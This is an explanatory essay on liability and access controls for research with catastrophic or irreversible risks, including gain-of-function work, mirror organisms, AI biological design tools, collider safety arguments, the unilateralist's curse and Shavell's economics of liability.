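# Liability and Access Controls for Research with Catastrophic and Irreversible Risks

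## The research at issue and the controls proposed for it

Some scientific experiments could harm people in every country if they went wrong. Since at least the 1970s, biologists have faced the questions of who should bear the risk of such experiments and who may decide to run them. In practice, the public has borne most of the risk, while scientists and their funders have made most of the decisions.

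The best-known case of scientists regulating their own research began when researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, whose Stanford laboratory had done some of that work, and his colleagues called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In 1975 scientists in the field met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety guidelines that became the basis for much later regulation. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, counts some 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist at the meeting. The people whom a mistake would have harmed had little representation. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda.

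A sharper dispute broke out in 2012, after several research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between mammals. Such experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities, are called gain-of-function research. Defenders said the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared that an accident or a malicious reader could start the pandemic it was meant to prevent. The US government paused funding for such work and hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess its risks and benefits. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), Gryphon quantified the risks but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

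Disputes like this one have led to proposals for two kinds of control. Liability would make those who do the research pay for the harm it causes. Access controls would give them certain scarce inputs, such as synthetic DNA or research grants, only if they accept checks and monitoring.

### What kind of harm

In 2022, Congress defined global catastrophic risk in the U.S. Code as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk, the extreme case, is the potential for human extinction. Congress's examples of such threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and accidental or intentional threats from new technologies. A laboratory infection that kills one technician falls well below this threshold.

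"Irreversible" is harder to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. He finds two more useful meanings. In economics, an irreversible step closes off choices that people may want later, once they know more. In environmental ethics, an irreversible harm is the loss of something different in kind from other goods, such as a species. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, offers a plainer test that suits laboratory organisms well. A loss is irreparable if nobody can restore the earlier state, or if the available remedies are inadequate.

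Living things meet that test more easily than most hazards because they reproduce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, explains the difference in *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*. Contamination may close a laboratory for a while and then end, but an infectious release can keep doing damage in one country after another without any further action by the laboratory.

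Harm is unpredictable when nobody can give a well-founded estimate of its likelihood or size, though this is a matter of degree. A laboratory accident can cause a pandemic only through a chain of events, and analysts can estimate the probability of each step from accident records and models of how disease spreads. But the records are incomplete, and some steps depend on things nobody can test directly, such as how well a new strain would spread among people. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer a rough number to none because people can debate it openly, and they point out that insurers already price the risks of terrorism and cyberattacks. They think the benefits of research are far harder to estimate because nobody can list the possible outcomes.

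A catastrophe could be accidental or deliberate. In the standard terms used by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, biosafety concerns accidental exposure or release during legitimate research, and biosecurity concerns the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, adds "information risk", the danger that a published study may help a stranger cause harm. The distinction matters for liability because a laboratory can be held responsible for its own accident, but an attacker may have no connection to the laboratory beyond having read its paper. Gryphon judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be at least as large as the risk from accidents, so a control that worked only on accidents would miss much of the danger.

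### Mirror organisms and AI-assisted design

Many molecules come in two forms that have the same chemical formula but mirror each other like left and right hands (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism, most likely a bacterium, would have all of these reversed. No mirror organism exists, and the first would have to be made in a laboratory, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins, stretches of mirror DNA and parts of the machinery of a mirror cell, but nothing that reproduces itself. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), by 38 scientists, put the capability at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror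 Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, gives a range of ten to thirty years. The 38 scientists oppose building a mirror organism because a mirror bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

AI-assisted biological design is already in daily use. Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data and then predict or design proteins, genes or whole genomes. One team used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues found no published study that experimentally demonstrates an AI-designed new human pathogen. General-purpose chatbots can also plan experiments and help when one fails. So far they have helped more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access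 to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, while a 2026 study of computer-based tasks found novices with AI about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models have improved much since mid-2025, and Chan and colleagues think the barrier posed by hands-on laboratory work could fall as AI systems learn to run automated laboratories.

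A control on mirror life aims to prevent a first creation that few people are in a position to attempt. AI design tools also speed up work on vaccines and antibiotics, so a control on them has to find a few dangerous users among a great many people doing useful work.

### Paying for harm

An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity brings to people who take no part in it. Suppose a man burns leaves in his garden on a dry afternoon and the fire spreads to the house next door. He gets a tidy garden, but his neighbour bears part of the risk. If nobody can make him pay for the damage, he has less reason to keep a hose ready or wait for rain.

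Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and the law can set this duty in two main ways. Suppose a man lights a fire that spreads to his neighbour's property. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less care than the law requires, for example by leaving the fire unattended. If he took every reasonable precaution and a freak gust carried the embers over the fence, the neighbour bears the loss. Under strict liability, he pays in both cases. Either rule can change what he does before he lights the fire, which is why NTI stresses that liability and insurance shape behaviour well before anything goes wrong.

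The people who choose an experiment gain knowledge, publications and grants, while much of the risk falls on strangers. A 2007 case shows how the type of liability can determine who pays when something goes wrong. Foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright, an animal-disease laboratory site in southern England. Nobody could show that a specific party had been negligent, so, Farquhar and colleagues report, prosecutors could not seek damages. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Strict liability would have removed the need to prove negligence, but a claimant would still have had to identify whose activity caused the outbreak.

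That last task gets harder when several organisations share the work. One company may supply the AI model, another may make the DNA, and a third may run the experiment. None of them sees the whole project, and it is hard to tell which was best placed to prevent a disaster.

### Checking before supply

An access control is a rule that lets a person obtain an input only after checks and on stated conditions. A full version has six steps, which are easiest to follow using an order for custom DNA as an example.

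1. The supplier checks identity: whether the customer is who they claim to be, and whether the laboratory they name exists and knows about the order.
2. The supplier checks purpose. It compares the ordered sequence with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and if something matches, it asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.
3. The supplier sets conditions, for instance that the material stays in a suitable laboratory and that the customer does not pass it on unchecked.
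4. The supplier keeps a record of who received what. Several requests that look innocent one by one may look different together.
5. The supplier reports suspicious requests to an authority that can investigate them.
6. The supplier or the authority withdraws access from anyone who breaks the terms.

Real schemes contain some or all of these steps. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, recommends that both sellers and customers verify each recipient of risky sequences and that everyone in the chain record the transfers, so that the checks also cover transfers after the first sale. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the White House's November 2026 policy on DNA for federally funded research, which also includes most of the six steps.

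The final step makes the others effective because a biologist who can no longer buy DNA can do little modern biology. The prospect of losing access gives a laboratory reason to comply even if nobody has been hurt and no court is involved. The controls are weakest against an insider, who passes the identity check honestly and has a plausible purpose.

### What makes a good control point

A control point, in the sense that matters here, is an input that dangerous work needs and that few enough suppliers provide for someone to check access. (Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any stage at which someone can apply a safeguard, including disease surveillance after a release.) Five tests separate a good control point from a poor one:

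1. Dangerous work needs the input. If a person can do the harmful thing without it, the checks only inconvenience everybody else.
2. Few suppliers provide it. A government can inspect a dozen companies more easily than ten thousand, and a customer whom one supplier turns away has fewer places to try next.
3. Substitutes are poor. A determined buyer will look for another route, such as a machine that makes the material in-house, a free copy on the internet or a private donor in place of a public grant.
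4. Someone can tell harmful use from harmless use. Biology is awkward here, because research on a disease and preparation for an attack can call for much the same materials and skills.
5. Ordinary users bear little burden. Nearly all requests come from people with no bad intent, so even a small delay adds up across a whole field.

Enriched uranium and plutonium do well on most of these tests. A nuclear bomb needs one or the other, few facilities can make them, and inspectors can weigh and count what exists. Chan and colleagues warn that biological materials and digital files are far harder to account for, and no biological input is likely to match that standard. The practical questions are how close each input comes to it and whether several imperfect controls together work better than one.

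Proposals differ in where they would place checks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats general AI models, specialised biological AI tools, biological data and DNA synthesis as separate places for prevention. Older controls apply to pathogens and funding, and a newer idea is to monitor the supply of mirror molecules. Together these make six candidates if the two kinds of AI are counted as one.

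| Input | What a researcher gets from it | Who could run the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA and RNA | A physical molecule that matches a sequence on a computer | Synthesis companies; makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the user's own laboratory |
| Pathogen samples | Live material to grow, study or alter | Culture collections and laboratories that hold stocks |
| Grants | Money for staff, equipment and time | Government agencies, charities and other funders |
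| AI models | Advice, predictions and new biological designs | Developers, and the cloud companies that run the models |
| Biological data | Material for training or adapting a model | Databases and institutions that hold the data |
| Mirror-image building blocks | The units from which chemists assemble mirror DNA and RNA | Chemical suppliers |

Some of these controls, such as those on grants, are in force, while others, such as monitoring purchases of mirror-image building blocks, are only ideas. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the White House issued a policy in July 2026 restricting two categories of dangerous research. Adamala and colleagues recommend only that governments and scientists consider systems to monitor purchases of the building blocks, and they want no new restrictions on the many uses of mirror molecules that are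 not aimed at making a living cell.

### After the harm or before it

Under liability, a court can order payment only after harm has happened and a claimant has traced it to a defendant who can pay. Liability prevents harm indirectly, because people who expect to pay take more care. That expectation is weak for the worst outcomes. Sundaram observes that no insurer could pay out after human extinction, and thinks much the same may be true of many severe catastrophes short of that. An access control acts before the harm, so it can stop a person who does not fear a lawsuit, but only if someone recognises the danger in advance.

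Liability and access controls also differ in who bears the risk and who decides whether to run the experiment. Liability puts the cost of any harm on those who run the experiment and leaves the decision to them. Farquhar and colleagues see leaving the decision to researchers as an advantage, because researchers are the best judges of a project's scientific merit. An access control gives part of that decision to a supplier, a funder or a government, but the public still bears the loss if the experiment goes ahead and ends badly.

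## Why irreversible harm changes the calculation

People learn about most dangers by experiencing them. A laboratory that contaminates a batch of cells, for example, throws it out and changes its procedure. Nobody can learn this way from a mistake that is both vast and permanent, so the decision to run an experiment that risks one has to rest on what people know beforehand. It may therefore be worth giving up some of the experiment's benefit to learn more first.

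### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, writing in the same year, worked out how to put a value on delay. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that someone wants to develop. The owner can leave the land alone this year and still build next year, but cannot bring back the wilderness after building. Keeping that choice open is valuable if the owner may learn something before making it. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

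In an invented example, an experiment would yield a benefit of 10 if a laboratory ran it today, but it carries a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 80. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2. A laboratory that could run the experiment only now or never would go ahead.

Now suppose the laboratory can wait a year. Waiting reduces the benefit to 8, perhaps because patients go without a treatment, but safer studies during that year reveal whether the danger is real. There is a 90% chance that there is no danger, in which case the laboratory runs the experiment and gains 8. Otherwise it cancels the experiment and gains nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with 2 for going ahead at once.

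But if the year reveals nothing, the laboratory faces the same risk for a smaller benefit, and the experiment's expected value falls to 8 − 0.1 × 80 = 0. The whole 7.2 therefore comes from learning. This fits *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014), which describes quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to hold back. With these numbers, waiting is better if the year's work has more than about a 28% chance of settling the question, since 0.28 × 7.2 is about 2, the value of proceeding immediately.

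So the case for delay depends on whether safe study can teach anything, and laboratory research differs from wild land in this respect. An owner can study a forest while it stands, but a virologist who wants to know how well an altered flu strain would spread may have to make the strain. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* lists efficient spread among people as one of four traits that define a potential pandemic pathogen, along with serious virulence, a lack of existing immunity in the population, and genetic difference from strains already in circulation. Researchers have tested for spread by passing altered viruses between ferrets, and a ban on making such strains would also end that source of information. Delay would help only if other work, on harmless fragments or on strains already in nature, could answer the same question.

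Mirror organisms are an easier case because researchers can expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins, which cannot reproduce, and learn something about whether the immune system would detect a mirror bacterium. Scientists disagree about how close to a living cell such work should come.

### Precaution and its costs

Option value gives a precise form to an older idea, the precautionary principle. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) describes the principle as the view that guarding against a plausible threat makes sense even before anyone has fully shown that the activity causes the harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the principle in its broad form. A regulator who tried to avoid every risk could neither allow nor forbid a new vaccine, because either choice might kill people.

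Sunstein nevertheless defends two narrower versions. If a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how likely or how large it is, they should sacrifice something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. If a harm would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend to neglect very unlikely disasters and politicians tend to postpone measures whose benefits will arrive long after they leave office. Both versions still require regulators to consider what a precaution would sacrifice, so neither leads automatically to a ban. By that test, holding off on a mirror organism appears to sacrifice little, while heavy restrictions on AI design tools would sacrifice much more because researchers already rely on them.

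Critics can object that delay also causes irreversible harm, since a patient who dies while a cure waits for approval is as permanently lost as anyone who dies in a laboratory outbreak. This is a good reason to count the harm from delay, as the example above does by cutting the benefit from 10 to 8, but it does not show that the two losses are equal. In that example, if safe study is certain to settle the question, waiting is still better than going ahead unless delay destroys more than three-quarters of the benefit. The objection is strongest for research that might itself prevent a pandemic, because the worst outcome of banning it could resemble the worst outcome of the experiment.

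In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that when experts can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between zero and one, prevention is rational if the harm would be worse than needlessly losing the benefit. Their rule avoids false precision, but it also removes probability from the decision. A regulator who followed it would give up a benefit of 10 to avoid a loss of 80, even without evidence that the loss was likely.

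This reasoning invites an objection known as "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. However little the man believes the stranger, a big enough promise makes handing it over look like a good bet. In the same way, anyone who can describe a big enough catastrophe could stop any project. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which concerns the risks of AI, answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI, but it doesn't resolve the objection for dangers that really are remote.

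*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a more general reply. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. But nobody knows how it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two imaginary dangers cancel out. A danger deserves weight when someone can explain how it would come about. Beyleveld and Brownsword quote a classification of risks from a German study of genetically modified crops. Some risks have both theory and evidence behind them. "Hypothetical" risks rest on accepted theory but lack the experience needed to set a probability, and "speculative" risks lack even a credible hypothesis. Mirror life belongs in the hypothetical group, because biologists can explain which immune defences a mirror bacterium might escape, and why.

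The hardest cases are those where someone has described a mechanism for catastrophe and experts think its probability is close to zero. Particle physicists have dealt with several such cases.

### How far to trust a very small number

If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. The authors may have made a mistake, and the chance that they did is probably much larger than one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

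P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the overall risk about a thousand times what the report stated. This correction matters only for very small estimates. It might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, which is a negligible difference.

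If anything, one in a thousand understates the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one and ten papers in every thousand if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals attract. Scientists once retracted five prominent papers on protein structure because a data-processing error had produced mirror images of the real structures. High stakes do not prevent such errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

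Ord and colleagues also examine the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began colliding gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State in 2000. Some people feared that it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched and eventually the whole planet. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. One influential version of this argument needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the argument was meant to estimate.

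Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

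Even the published figures are inconsistent. Ord and colleagues give the upper bound from the 30-step argument as two in a billion per year of operation. The judge Richard Posner, citing the same physicists, gives it as one in 5 million, which is a hundred times higher. A critic found mistakes in how different versions of the physicists' paper stated the probabilities.

The main test case for Ord and colleagues is the Large Hadron Collider, RHIC's more powerful successor at CERN. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of a far smaller chance, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that the machine would create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable to one part in 10⁴⁰. The safety analysis he wrote with a colleague gave no probability, and Ord and colleagues think its structure was sound. Mangano and his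 colleague argued that black holes would evaporate; that if they did not, they would carry an electric charge, so their effects would also have appeared in nature; and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of old stars exposed to cosmic rays still ruled out any rapid danger. An error in one argument does not undermine the others unless they share it. Even so, Ord and colleagues wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

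The weak point in Ord and colleagues' reasoning is their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. They use one in a thousand for illustration and admit that people have very little idea what the figure should be. If it were one in a billion, the possibility of a failed argument would add almost nothing to the estimated risk. But anyone who chose that figure would need a reason for such confidence that didn't depend on the failed argument.

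In biology, the lesson applies mainly to assurances that a risk is negligible, such as a claim that a new organism has no realistic chance of surviving outside the laboratory. Such a claim is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and nobody can fully test that theory without making the organism. An estimate of accident risk based on laboratory records may also be too high or too low, but if it is already fairly high, correcting it hardly matters.

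### One laboratory is enough

The discussion so far has been about a single laboratory or regulator deciding whether an experiment should go ahead. In practice, many laboratories may be able to run the same experiment, and if one does, the others' waiting achieves nothing.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why mistakes are more likely when any one of several groups can act alone, even if everyone means well. Suppose 20 laboratories consider an experiment that is too dangerous to run, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every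 other bidder thought the item was worth less.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each scientist estimates the experiment's value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The group leans towards action even though nobody is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic scientist can proceed alone. A scientist who understands this can compensate by asking whether they would still favour the experiment if they learned that nobody else did. The more people who could act, the better an experiment should look before anyone proceeds. Alternatively, scientists can leave the decision to a law, a vote or a shared moratorium like the one American biologists used for recombinant DNA in 1974.

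The synthesis of horsepox may be a real example. Canadian academics with drug-industry funding built the virus, a close relative of smallpox that no longer exists in nature, as a candidate vaccine (Epstein, 2023, *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*). Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of one scientist in a hundred pursuing work that ought to have been left alone. The answer depends partly on why other scientists had not made the virus. The case fits the model if they had considered it and judged it too dangerous, but if they simply had no use for it, their inaction is weak evidence about the risk.

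A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, raises a serious objection from history. It emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were deferential enough to benefit from a push towards independence. Modern scientists win prizes for being first and need no such push. One might add that the past is a poor guide to this class of risk, since the historical record cannot include a gamble that ended civilisation.

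The 64% figure also depends on the laboratories making mistakes independently, which real laboratories do not do, because they read the same journals, train in the same methods and may rely on the same safety report. If all 20 always reached the same decision, the chance of a wrong one would fall to 5%, the same as for a single laboratory. But a vote among them would then be useless, as the hypothetical cases below show.

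| How the 20 laboratories make mistakes | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Chance that a majority votes to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| In four groups of five, each group always agreeing | 19% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All together | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors make a lone laboratory less likely to proceed when others hold back, but they also make agreement weaker evidence. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Asking 19 more virologists adds little if all of them trust the same model of how flu spreads. A reviewer with different training and no stake in the result may add more.

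The same arithmetic applies to access controls. If any one of 20 DNA suppliers can fill a dangerous order, the customer needs only one to make a mistake. Requiring approval from all five reviewers of an experiment creates the opposite risk, that good projects will be blocked. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of good projects, about 23% will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues see this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

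### Posner's review board

A single body with power over a whole field would avoid both problems, at least within one country. Posner, then a federal appeals judge, proposed one in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes the proposal and gives a physicist's response. Posner wanted Congress to consider sending every research project in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, to a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board. The board would forbid any project it found to create "an undue risk to human survival".

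Posner complained that physicists had been judging their own experiments. He thought the four who reviewed RHIC's safety had strong motives to see it run. He cited physicist Francesco Calogero's suggestion that Brookhaven appoint a blue team to assess the risks objectively and a red team to try in earnest to prove the experiments dangerous. Ord and colleagues recommend the same thing.

Kapusta calls Posner's view legitimate, though different from most scientists' view, and he defends the committee. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration, and its two theorists had not written a paper together before the report. He says physicists relish attacking one another's calculations. He grants that two opposing teams would make good sense to lawyers, because in court each side is expected to push its own case and can lose even when it is right. He also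 warns that the collider's one-in-5-million figure differs from lottery odds. Somebody eventually wins a lottery, but the collider figure mostly reflects doubt about whether the laws of nature permit the disaster at all. If they do not, the machine can run forever without causing it. He knows of no professional physicist who is truly worried, and he mainly wants physicists to explain themselves better to the public.

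His defence shows only that the reviewers were independent of one another, not of their field. All four were physicists who had reason to want the collider to run, and their mutual criticism did not catch the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found. Kapusta's own history also supports Posner. In the 1970s some physicists wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, could create a dense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. The head of the laboratory's nuclear science division recruited a committee that included himself and one of the two physicists best known for proposing such matter. The committee met for a day and a half and unanimously found no danger. The director's office could not find a copy of its one-page report when Kapusta later asked for one.

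Johnson observes that American agencies that regulate private firms often step in at a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet the Department of Energy started RHIC after one risk model had put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the planet, a figure the reviewers later changed to one in 100,000. The reviewers had other arguments for safety, so neither number was their best estimate, but their report described the first figure as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson would rather have judges than a board review such decisions, though courts have mostly avoided doing so.

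Scientists sometimes act against their own interests. Berg and his colleagues stood to gain from the experiments they asked others to stop in 1974, and the 38 scientists who oppose mirror organisms include people who work in the fields that would build one. But compliance with those appeals is voluntary. A federal board could make restrictions mandatory, but only in the United States, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can shift the unilateralist's curse from scientists to countries, so that the country with the most favorable view of an experiment becomes the one most likely to allow it.

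## How liability affects a laboratory's choices, and where it fails

Liability changes what a laboratory stands to lose if it makes a bad decision about an experiment, but leaves the decision with the laboratory, whereas a review board like Posner's would take it away. Much of the standard theory of how this works comes from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell.

### How much care, and how much research

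Suppose a laboratory spends an amount x on care, such as better air filters, training and inspections. An accident would cause harm H, and its probability p(x) falls as the laboratory spends more. Society bears both the cost of the care and the risk of the harm, so it wants the sum

x + p(x)H

to be as small as possible. In general, the sum is smallest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. In the invented study below, an accident would cause $100 million of harm.

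| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 5% | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | 3% | $3 million | $5 million |
| $3 million | 2.5% | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |

The best choice is to spend $2 million on precautions. A third million would prevent only half a million dollars of expected harm, so a laboratory can also spend too much.

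Under strict liability, the laboratory pays for both its precautions and any harm, so the last column is its own expected bill. It chooses to spend $2 million out of self-interest, and the government doesn't need to know the figures in the table. Under negligence, a court has to work out that $2 million is the proper level of care. If the court gets this right, the laboratory again spends $2 million, because it would then owe nothing after an accident, whereas spending $1 million would leave it with an expected bill of $6 million.

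Negligence and strict liability lead laboratories to do different amounts of risky work. Even with proper care, the study carries $3 million of expected harm. Suppose it is worth $4 million to the laboratory and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence the laboratory pays only the $2 million cost of care, so it comes out $2 million ahead and runs the study. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm, which raises its costs to $5 million, so it drops the study. That is the better outcome for society. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, makes the same point about driving. Under negligence, a careful motorist owes nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, and so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether a trip is worthwhile.

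When research could cause a catastrophe, the main question is often whether to run an experiment at all, and legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law covers that decision. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that courts ask whether a driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have done. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), however, argues that courts can find it negligent to do something at all if no way of doing it is safe enough.

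Both are writing about AI companies, but the dispute also applies to a virologist who makes a transmissible flu strain when harmless fragments would have answered the research question. A court could describe the virologist's choice as too much risky research or as too little care in doing research. Ramakrishnan seems right that a court is free to choose the second description, but a laboratory deciding whether to go ahead cannot be sure that it will.

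### When the harm exceeds the assets

All of this assumes the laboratory can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers people and firms that cannot. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, since that is all they have. Similarly, a laboratory whose assets A are smaller than the harm H will minimise x + p(x)A, and if A is small enough it will take no care.

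A hypothetical laboratory has assets of $1 billion and works on a pathogen whose escape would cost the world $1 trillion. Extra containment would cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an escape from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a reduction of 0.00009.

- Society avoids 0.00009 × $1 trillion = $90 million of expected harm a year, for $5 million.
- The laboratory avoids 0.00009 × $1 billion = $90,000 of expected loss a year, for the same $5 million.

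The laboratory declines. It would need assets of about $56 billion before the containment paid for itself.

A laboratory with $1 billion in assets also has no financial reason to care how far the damages from an escape would exceed that amount. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so the laboratory's assets would cover about 100 deaths. An outbreak that killed a few hundred people would therefore cost the laboratory as much as one that killed millions.

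Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care removes the threat of damages entirely under negligence but only makes damages less likely under strict liability. In the example, if a court required the extra containment, complying would save the laboratory $100,000 a year in expected damages instead of $90,000, a difference too slight to make it add the containment.

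*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money and not just effort. A likely reason appears in one of Shavell's footnotes. Money that a laboratory spends on filters is no longer available to compensate victims, so if the laboratory goes bankrupt, the victims bear part of the filters' cost. At the odds in the example, this effect is worth about $50 a year.

Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule partly because of its advantage near bankruptcy. In his example, an AI developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

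| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

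Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic regime. Negligence leads it to choose the advanced regime if courts treat that as the standard of care, because the developer would then spend $50 million and face no liability, whereas the basic regime would cost it $60 million including expected liability. Negligence would not lead a purely self-interested developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, though Ramakrishnan thinks it would provide a significant incentive to do so. That regime costs twice what the developer could expect to lose by taking no precautions, so if courts required it, the developer would choose the basic regime instead. A court that knew the developer's finances might therefore get more safety by requiring only the advanced regime.

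### Shavell's four considerations

Governments can also impose safety rules directly. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability lets the people doing the work choose the precautions, which is an advantage if they understand its dangers better than officials do. This is Weil's main reason for favouring liability. He doubts that Congress knows how to make an AI system safe, and would rather give the companies a reason to find out. A virologist likewise knows her own procedures better than an inspector does.

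But the deterrent effect of liability depends on the laboratory's own estimate of the risk. A laboratory that wrongly thinks an escape is impossible expects to pay nothing, however large the damages would be. In the earlier example of 20 laboratories considering the same dangerous experiment, those that go ahead have underestimated the danger, so the threat of damages has the least effect on the laboratories that most need to be deterred. Weil would address this by making insurance compulsory, so that a more cautious insurer also assesses the risk.

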